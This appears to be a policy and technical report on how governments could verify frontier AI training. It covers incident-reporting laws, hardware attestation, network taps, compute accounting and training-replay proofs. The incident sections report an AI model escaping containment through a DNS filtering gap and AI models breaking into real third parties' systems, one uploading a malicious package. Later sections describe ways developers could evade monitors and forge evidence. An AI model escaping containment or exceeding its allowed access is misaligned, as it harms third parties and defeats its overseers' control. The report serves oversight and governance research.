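China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) work more like a licensing scheme. A company that offers the public a service that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. When officials inspect the service, the company must explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its workers labelled it.

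A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment, which includes a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data. 96% of them must be acceptable. This gives a reasonable estimate of how common banned material is, but it can't show that there is none. If one item in 10,000 is forbidden, a sample of 4,000 has about a two-in-three chance of missing all of them. Most of the standard deals with what a model may say. The measures don't apply to a model the company keeps for its own research.

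### OpenAI's September pause

Two 2026 events show what these duties produce in practice. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model was in a restricted training environment and found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. TechSpot's headline also says the kill switch failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different behaviour in its headline, and reports that the pause was the company's second in three months. TechSpot used OpenAI's own incident report to distinguish the two episodes.

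Of the three US state laws, only SB 53 was in force. Its first three types of incident apply only if there is a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that gets around a control by finding a hole in a filter may not have deceived anyone. The research model may also have fallen below the act's compute threshold, and the emergency office has no way to check whether it did.

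If the incident did qualify and OpenAI discovered it on the day it happened, the report would have been due on 5 October, four days after the pause ended. It could have consisted of a date, a reason and a few plain sentences. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made the report due on 23 September, when officials could still have asked questions before training resumed.

OpenAI might have mentioned the escape later in its regular summary of internal risk, perhaps in December if it reports every three months. But the summary covers the company's risk assessments, which need not include individual events, and the act does not specify whether a model still in training counts as in "internal use". The EU's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and a research model may never reach that market.

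Most of what the public knows about this episode, including the reason for the pause and the changes that followed, therefore comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI may also have filed a confidential report with California, but that report would be exempt from the state's public records law.

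### Anthropic's four break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real third parties' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

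California had already faced a similar case. After OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same reasoning would probably exclude Anthropic's four cases. Nothing suggests that they caused deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did, so it is hard to argue that the models deceived their developer.

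That last finding is the most worth checking, because it determines whether the fourth type of incident applies and it relies on the company's reading of its own records. SB 53 gives the state no way to read the transcripts and reach its own conclusion.

The European code might have required a report within five days, if the models were on the EU market and the break-ins counted as serious incidents. Such a report would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office learned of the break-ins before the public did.

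Outside testing complicates the duty to report. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a Meta model that hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. The testing company may hold the first records of such a mistake, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer. Governments can also find incidents themselves. British government testers reported a separate case that Anthropic's count of four excludes.

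### Subpoenas after the fact

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, can obtain the documents behind a company's public statements. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

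Investigators can subpoena emails, logs and drafts that a company would leave out of a summary, and an executive who lies under oath commits a crime. This is much better evidence about a specific event than SB 53's short statement. But investigators need to know roughly what to ask for, and the companies' own announcements probably supplied many of the leads. Investigators can also obtain only records that still exist, and although SB 53 requires developers to keep the text they redact, it has no general rule for keeping training logs or old checkpoints. The agency's legal authority also requires it to connect what it finds to unfair or deceptive conduct, which a dangerous training run may not involve.

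### What California still cannot verify

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues think the approach is worth keeping because it produces evidence for later laws without locking in today's practices. They think California still needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, a way to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could fully automate AI research.

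In identifying the first gap, the study accepts much of what Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued a year earlier. California can compare a company's filings with its published framework and notice contradictions, but it can't yet establish for itself that a test produced the score the company reported or that the company's safeguards work as described. The second gap is easier to fix, because it mainly requires a broader definition of an incident and more detailed reports. The study also leaves the state to decide how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports.

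OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September 2026 the Governor of California ordered state officials to consider independent verification of companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The officials must also consider a definition of incidents that would cover the recent cases of lost control.

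The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further and include safety standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, and independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Most of this would require new legislation. California has already passed a law to certify independent verification organisations, but the state has until May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria.

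## Can chips and data centres report on the work they do?

A regulator could rely less on companies' filings if the machines that train models also produced evidence. The chips can sign statements about their own software, and equipment around them, such as meters on power cables and recorders on network cables, could provide further evidence. This equipment records much less detail than the chips have access to, but it is easier to protect from tampering by the chips' owner.

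### How a chip signs a statement about its software

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. It usually takes four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nobody should be able to read the secret key afterwards, including the chip's owner.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its built-in software before running it, which engineers call secure boot. It also takes a hash of each piece of software as it loads, which produces a list of fingerprints.
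3. The regulator's computer sends the chip a random number. The chip adds its list of fingerprints, signs the result with the secret key and sends it back.
4. The regulator's computer uses the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the reply, and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The random number rules out an old reply, which would contain a different number.

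According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a fused key, secure boot and signed reports of this kind. It also has a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. A developer can send encrypted files to an enclave and release the decryption key only after the enclave has attested that it is running the agreed program.

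A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not what the program was used for. The same training software can produce a translation model or a model that helps with cyberattacks, depending on the data and settings. If all 20,000 chips in the example cluster attested on 1 March that they were running approved training software, their reports would look the same whether the chips were training the declared model or a secret one.

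Baker and colleagues suggest a fuller record, in which approved system software logs the code, weights and data that each job uses and the chip signs the result. A regulator could then compare the record with the developer's declaration. But a developer might disguise the files, for example by hiding a forbidden model's weights inside harmless-looking output, and nobody has a complete method for detecting this. The developer could also delete records, so each chip would need a protected counter of how many it had signed. And it could connect chips that keep no records to chips that do, so the chips would have to check one another.

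A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a purpose-built meter, and another four years to get it into enough data centres.

Scale is another obstacle, since the example run used 20,000 chips. Ansari found in an April 2026 review of the field that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had said that a later generation would. He therefore considers enclaves better suited to small, self-contained checks than to certifying a whole training run.

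### When the owner is the party being checked

Chip companies designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent computers. A hospital that processes records on a cloud company's machine wants protection from that company's staff and other customers, but the cloud company has little reason to take its own servers apart. Chip companies generally don't promise that enclaves will stop sophisticated physical attacks. A regulator faces a greater risk of such attacks, because the company under examination keeps the chips in its own building for years and may gain a great deal by breaking into them.

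In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated commercial enclaves, including recent products from Intel and AMD. The attacks required access to the machine but no specialised chip laboratory, and some of them extracted keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a machine that is running different software, and the regulator's computer will accept it. A hospital can still reasonably use these enclaves if it trusts the cloud company to guard its machines, but a regulator investigating that company can't assume it will.

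The earlier record was also poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security features. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but a flaw in the silicon stays until someone replaces the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Attestation can still help a domestic regulator. A company that wants to forge an attestation must assign engineers to open servers and extract keys, and any of them could report the company. A forged signature is also much harder to excuse than an optimistic estimate on a form. Seals and cameras on the machines would further raise the risk of being caught. Ansari argues that governance hardware should leave evidence of tampering even if it can't make tampering impossible.

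Against a rival state, the argument is weaker. A state has laboratories that can edit individual chips, but Ansari worries more that it could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, putting it in every chip of that type. Cankaya's response in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is to assume that a country does not trust any chip it did not make itself, even after an inspection. His proposed system relies on recorders outside the AI chips, repeated calculations on hardware from different suppliers, and physical guards. He thinks it should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

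### Taps, interlocks and sealed boxes

Baker and colleagues also expect separate devices to be easier to secure. Engineers can keep them simple, buy them from trusted suppliers and install them beside chips that are already in use. Their 2025 assessment of the main obstacles, set beside Ansari's 2026 ratings, suggests that the easiest devices to install give the roughest information:

| Method | Can it be added to existing chips? | Main obstacles, 2025 | Readiness, 2026 |
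|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Only if the chip already has the feature | Weak hardware security, untrusted suppliers | Near-term with commercial security; needs research for use against states |
| Network taps | Yes between servers; very hard between individual chips | No complete way to analyse the traffic | Not rated separately |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Yes | Imprecise readings, unsolved analysis | Usable now for rough detection |
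| Sealed boxes with a monitoring processor | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Resistance to tampering | Needs research |

Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange the results of their calculations, so a tap can collect evidence about what they are computing. A connection between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and the connections between individual chips are faster still, so taps would have to record random samples. If the cluster encrypts its internal traffic, the developer would also have to make the keys available in some protected way.

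Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid much of this by tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the regulator only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. The regulator later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must put the matching data into a protected facility, where a program checks whether the declared work explains it. The developer can monitor the line to the regulator through a passive optical splitter to check that it carries only hashes.

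Random checks work well here because the number needed doesn't grow with the traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The device also changes packet timing and rewrites spare header fields, where a developer might otherwise hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues intend the design for existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. It is still a design, and it depends on guards to ensure there is no untapped cable or hidden radio. The developer must also store its users' conversations for as long as the regulator might ask about them, which creates a large new collection of private data.

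A tap at the edge of a data centre aims to stop anyone from getting a secret model out, but does not stop them from training one inside. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another 2026 design, limits how much information can escape. All traffic passes through a device called an interlock, which records commitments to that traffic. The regulator then picks an output at random, and the developer must show that an approved computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. If the computation predicts a word almost perfectly, the choice of that word can carry hardly any hidden information.

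If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 130,000, a token that nobody checks can carry 17 bits of hidden information. A developer could then smuggle out the K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes of weights in about 360 billion tokens. If recomputation leaves only a tenth of a bit unexplained per token, the same weights would take about 60 trillion tokens. Small secrets are harder to contain. If a developer learned from hidden experiments that a new training method works, a few sentences would be enough to pass that on.

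The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware. The recomputation could take place in a guarded enclosure or use a zero-knowledge proof, which would reveal nothing about the model beyond the result. The prototype is still only planned, so how well the design would limit leaks in practice is unknown. That depends largely on how exactly one computer can reproduce another's output, because a message could be hidden in any differences that occur innocently.

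*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitoring design called FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip and its memory in a sealed box with a second processor, through which all the chip's data and instructions pass. The second processor could add up the chip's operations, combine its total with those from other boxes, and sign a claim such as "this model took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train" without revealing the exact number. If someone opens the box, a separate circuit erases the signing key and could also blow tiny fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

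This would give a regulator far more information than a meter could, and the same processor could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run that had no licence. That power is a political problem, because few countries would want to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules. Existing servers could perhaps be put in simpler sealed enclosures, but the full design needs new hardware.

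### Accounting for a year of computing

Compute accounting means checking that declared uses add up to everything a data centre could have computed. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. The declared training run accounts for 14% of that. The remaining 86% would be enough for six more runs that size, so the developer has to show that it was used for other declared training, serving users or experiments, or that the chips were idle.

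Suppose the developer says the cluster also produced 100 trillion tokens for users. At 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, that accounts for another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 16%. But chips often have lower utilisation when they serve users, because they spend much of their time waiting for weights from memory. At 10% utilisation, those tokens would occupy the whole cluster for 231 days. The training run took 52 days, which leaves 82 days for everything else.

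The result depends heavily on the 10% utilisation figure. If the developer had actually served its users at 20% utilisation, it would have finished in half the time and had 116 spare days, enough to secretly train the example model twice more. The regulator can't look up the right figure because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software.

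Baker and colleagues describe three ways a regulator could check for undeclared work. The regulator could assume that the developer did all its declared work about as efficiently as anyone can, and ask for an explanation of any chip time left over. This makes work harder to hide, but an honest company with slow software may come under suspicion. The regulator could instead estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw. Or it could check whether power use and network traffic over time match the pattern that the declared jobs should produce.

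A developer can also overstate its computing work by declaring the same job twice, or by submitting code with extra steps that the chips never ran. To catch this, the regulator needs a way to check the declared work, such as having a trusted computer rerun samples of it.

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so its power draw gives some indication of how much work it is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how far this limits a developer who hides work, using Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. It found that the energy per operation varies a great deal with the numbers the chip multiplies and the format it stores them in. A developer can therefore run its declared work in a way that uses little energy, claim that it used more, and use the difference for other work.

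Kimpson and colleagues found that an energy meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity, even if the regulator knows which number format the declared work used. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast.) That is a theoretical worst case, but in a test they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising the energy total above what a run with no hidden work could use. If the regulator could repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the worst case would fall to about 34%. With every further restriction they considered, including assumptions about the kind of work being hidden, it would fall to 5.9%. Some of those restrictions require the regulator to know the chip's clock speed, and no reliable way to check that from outside is ready for use.

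Even 5.9% is a lot of computing in a large cluster. The example cluster could do 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year at peak speed, and 5.9% of that is 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, slightly more than the entire example run. The measurements come from individual chips of one model, so the figure for a real data centre could be higher or lower. They suggest that power meters are most useful for detecting crude lies, such as an operator claiming that a cluster is idle when it draws nearly full power for two months.

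### Why training and serving look alike

Even if a developer reports the right total amount of computing, it can mislabel some of the work. The easiest way to hide training may be to report it as running models for users, since the same chips do both with much the same arithmetic.

In ordinary pretraining, chips exchange updates after each batch of data, which gives their power use and network traffic a recognisable rhythm. Demand from users is more likely to rise and fall with the time of day. Cloud companies could use classifiers to look for signs like these, but Ansari found no published study of how often detection from power use raises false alarms. Developers can also make the rhythm less obvious. The widely separated computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

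Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because generating attempts at tasks uses the same calculations as answering a customer. A developer could generate the attempts in a declared data centre, call them customer traffic, and send them elsewhere for the step that changes the weights. A tap that records the text would not necessarily reveal this, because the declared model did produce that text.

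*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests requiring proof of how more than 95% of a cluster's computation was used, so that a developer could use at most 5% to generate such attempts in secret. Over a year, 5% of the example cluster's computation equals about 18 days of running the whole cluster. At 10% utilisation, that is long enough to generate almost 8 trillion tokens, eight times as many as in the earlier reinforcement learning example. The cap would prevent a secret effort on the scale of the whole cluster but could still allow a substantial one.

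The distinction between training a model and serving users may also matter less over time. If developers continually train models on the work those models do for users, the same computing job will do both. A rule that limits training but exempts service would then need a new definition of training before any device could help enforce it.

### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

None of these devices can monitor a building that the regulator doesn't know about. Investigators can look for such a building directly, or look for its electricity supply or its chips.

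Satellite images can show construction and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. Power demand is another clue. If each chip in the example cluster needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster draws 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 average American homes. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size, but it couldn't tell whether the customer was training a language model or simulating the climate. A government that wanted to hide the site could put it underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power.

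Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state could probably evade them. They still think such methods are useful, since each precaution a state takes to hide a data centre involves more people and suppliers who might reveal it. A state that wanted to build one underwater, for example, would find very few companies that know how. Inspectors could also compare a known data centre with its building plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

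Chips are easier to trace than buildings because few factories make the advanced ones. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories for the relevant generations of chip as of 2023. A government could require each chip to have a number in a register that records every sale until the chip is destroyed. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose the register contains a million chips and a company has diverted 20,000 of them to a secret cluster the size of the one in the example. If inspectors ask to see 200 chips at random, the chance that they pick none of the diverted ones is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or less than 2%.

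A chip register works only if owners can't show the same chip twice under different numbers, so the chips need identifiers that are hard to copy. It also misses chips sold before it began, unless the government can trace them afterwards. Customs records can help trace those chips, because unusual trade through a third country may point to smuggling. Ansari rates this kind of analysis as usable now and a full register as achievable in the near term.

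A secret project could also spread its chips across many small sites, none of which would stand out on a satellite image or an electricity bill. Start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. It is unclear whether this can work for the largest models. A chip register would still help, because the project would need roughly as many chips wherever it put them.

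Chips can also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari also rates the software version as near-term, and the H100 already has the security features it would need.

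The check relies on the same kind of secret key as attestation. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could install it in another machine near the server. That machine would then respond to the check while the real chip was used abroad. This is probably too much work for a smuggler moving thousands of chips, but a government might attempt it.

American lawmakers have proposed using location checks to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. It would not require chips to report what they were computing.

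## Can a developer prove how a model was trained without revealing it?

Attestation can show which program a chip loaded, and meters can show roughly how hard it worked, but neither shows what data a model was trained on or how long it trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes working out both from the weights. Training changes the weights at every step, and their values at any moment depend on all the data and settings the run has used so far, so a copy saved partway through contains evidence of how the model was trained up to that point.

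In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip interrupts its work at random moments, about once every ten days. The software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and keeps a hash of the copy where the chip's owner can't change it. The moments have to be random, or a developer could load harmless weights just before each one. For every run, the developer also keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data in the order it was used, the settings, and regular checkpoints. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each one. Even small runs need transcripts, because inspectors can't tell from a hash whether the weights came from a frontier model or a small experiment.

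### The number of chips to inspect

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a year to train a forbidden model with 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At peak speed, it would need 314 chips. Real chips are slower, so the company would need more, which makes the run easier to find. A chip that saves a hash every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance (0.314% × 95%) of holding evidence, and the chance that inspectors check n chips and find nothing is:

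(1 − 0.00298)<sup>n</sup>

This falls to 10% at 771 chips a year, so inspectors who check that many catch the run 90% of the time. Shavit's figures for other cases show how much easier large runs are to catch:

| Size of the run | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
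| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that policing runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP worldwide would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. These figures are for catching a run that reaches twice the legal limit. A hash from before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the run has not yet broken any rule.

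The scheme needs chips that a determined owner can't tamper with unnoticed, and many chips already in use lack the necessary features. It also needs a way to tell a real transcript from an invented one. Most later research has been on transcripts, which are useful even without special chips because a regulator can ask for the transcript of any run the developer declares.

### Commit, then replay

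A regulator could check a transcript by repeating the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. Replay means recomputing only a random sample of it:

1. Before training, the developer sends the regulator hashes of the code, the settings, the random seed that generates the starting weights, and the data in the order the run will use it.
2. During the run, the software saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and the developer sends a hash of each one. The stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment.
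3. After the run, the regulator picks segments at random.
4. For each of these, the developer loads the starting checkpoint, data and code onto a machine that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The machine confirms that their hashes match the commitments.
5. The machine repeats the segment's training steps and measures how far its weights are from the next recorded checkpoint.
6. If the distance is within an agreed tolerance, the machine reports a pass.

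The regulator learns only whether each segment passed. The developer must commit to everything before it knows which segments the regulator will pick, so it can't alter just those to pass.

If the regulator replays a share r of the segments and k segments are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is about (1 − r)<sup>k</sup>. In a run with 10,000 segments, replaying 300 takes about 3% of the original computing. If 1% of the segments are false, k is 100 and the chance of missing them all is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%, so the regulator catches the developer about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% are false, the regulator catches the developer about 26% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the regulator would have to replay about 2,600 segments, roughly a quarter of the run.

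Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for replay but take more storage. The K2 flagship's pretraining produced about 1,800 checkpoints. Replaying about 276 of the segments between them, or 15% of the run, would give a 95% chance of catching cheating in 1% of the segments. Saving 10,000 checkpoints of 758 gigabytes each would take 7.6 petabytes, and replay also needs the running averages that the training software uses to size each adjustment. The K2 Team deleted most of its checkpoints during training, so a regulator that wants to use replay has to tell developers what to keep before training starts.

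A 26% chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a company. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover faces an EU fine of up to $600 million, so the expected fine could be $156 million, about three times the cost of the example training run. But a government that expects a military advantage may well take the risk. Shavit suggests that regulators could also keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, because the developer must commit to a transcript before it knows how anyone will examine it.

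A developer may need to fake only one segment. It could train one model on the declared data and another on banned data, then submit the first model's checkpoints with the second model's weights at the end. Only the segment between the two models would be false, and 300 replays have a 3% chance of including it. The regulator therefore also needs tests that take little compute, so that it can run them on every segment. The simplest is to look for an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints.

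### Why honest replays disagree

Replay is harder because the same training steps don't always produce the same weights. Chips round results to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In an example from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), a computer adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order, rounds the total to 16 bits, and gets 23.390625. If it adds the 0.2 before the 13.16, it gets 23.375.

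A chip splits large sums among thousands of small processors, and different types of chip split them differently. Small delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order in which they are added, which can slightly change the result. Later steps build on these differences, so two runs of the same training gradually drift apart even if the developer is honest. The regulator has to tolerate some drift, and a dishonest developer can try to hide cheating within that tolerance.

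The original replay method, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), compares the weights directly. It was meant to settle disputes about who owns a model, where the forger has a stolen copy and doesn't want to pay for a full training run. Other researchers soon forged transcripts that passed. A forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or alter the training examples so that each step moves the weights towards a chosen target.

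Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block both tricks by making the developer commit to the random seed and the data order before training. They also found a way to test every segment of the training run. A model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer used the listed data in segment 400, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should be noticeably better at predicting it than the previous checkpoint. The effect showed up in GPT-2 and in models with up to 1 billion weights, and the tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation a run requires. But they will almost certainly miss a developer who swaps only a few examples, and the person running them sees the data, code and weights.

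Srivastava and colleagues instead remove the drift. The developer and auditor both calculate with extra digits and regularly round back to fewer, which usually erases the differences. Occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded in the close cases and the auditor copies those choices. This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

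When honest runs match exactly, the developer and auditor can compare hashes without allowing for small differences. If the final hashes differ, they can find the first mismatch by binary search, comparing the hashes from halfway through the run and then repeating this within the half that contains the mismatch. With 10,000 checkpoints, 14 comparisons are enough to find the segment where the runs diverge, and a judge has to repeat only that segment. Engineers call this approach optimistic because everyone accepts the result unless somebody challenges it. To make a challenge, however, the auditor has to repeat the whole run.

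In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept the drift but measure it differently. They compare gradients, the adjustments that training would make next, and set the tolerance using honest replays on ten types of chip. They tested this while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and three other text and image models. The strictest tolerance wrongly rejected up to 0.43% of honest steps. At that rate, an honest developer would have a 73% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 replays. For actual use, they triple the tolerance. In their main attack tests, this setting rejected no honest segments and caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, such as leaving out a tenth of a batch of data. The highest false alarm rate they found was 1.1%, when they set the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another.

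They also tried a cheater who knows the tolerance and stays just inside it to change Qwen3-4B's answers in 100 chosen cases. With no checks, the cheater succeeded in 86. The memorisation test from Choi and colleagues didn't reduce that number. Comparing weights stopped every attempt when the auditor replayed single steps, but none when each segment was 2,000 steps long. Comparing gradients stopped every attempt at both lengths. In a similar attack that changed all ten of its targets, the model's token accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points, so ordinary test scores wouldn't have revealed the attack.

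With a committee of five auditors and 5% of the segments replayed, the method added 14.3% to the cost of training. That test adjusted only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, so it is weak evidence of the cost for a frontier run. The auditors also see the training data and checkpoints, which a developer with secrets would want to withhold.

### Replay inside a secure enclave

One way to keep the auditors from seeing anything is to replay the segments in a secure enclave on the developer's premises. Enclaves are too small to hold a large model and everything needed to train it, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the developer records and hashes only the numbers that pass between blocks. The enclave can later repeat one block's calculations from the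 recorded inputs and compare the result with the recorded outputs.

Recording added 11–28% to the time needed to fine-tune Qwen3-14B and 18–36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the size of the blocks. Each check took between 30 seconds and two minutes for Qwen3-14B. The chance of catching a cheater depends heavily on what the cheater did. If a developer skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. If it tampers with a tenth of the weights at a single step, the auditor has to check half the blocks for an even chance of catching it. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of cheating can improve the odds considerably by choosing which blocks to check. For poisoned training data, checking a tenth of the blocks where data enters the model works far better than checking a fifth of all blocks.

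The method was designed for customers who supply their own data to a cloud company. A regulator doesn't have the developer's data, so it would also need the developer to commit to a dataset before training. Storage is another obstacle. The smallest record for Qwen3-14B took 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, and at that rate 2 billion examples would take about 175 petabytes. The result is also only as trustworthy as the enclave, which the developer keeps in its own building.

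### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof would convince the regulator without a trusted machine. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

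Random questions can also check arithmetic. Most of the computation in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check whether C is the product of tables A and B, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the tables without showing them to the checker, then answers random questions, and the checker tests the answers against the commitments.

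These proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review systems that prove a single step of fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the 52-day example run would take 142 years on the same chips. Proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, often with 256-bit numbers, while AI chips get their speed from rough arithmetic with 8 or 16 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. For one step with a 7-billion-weight model, these results fill 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, so the software has to process the layers one at a time.

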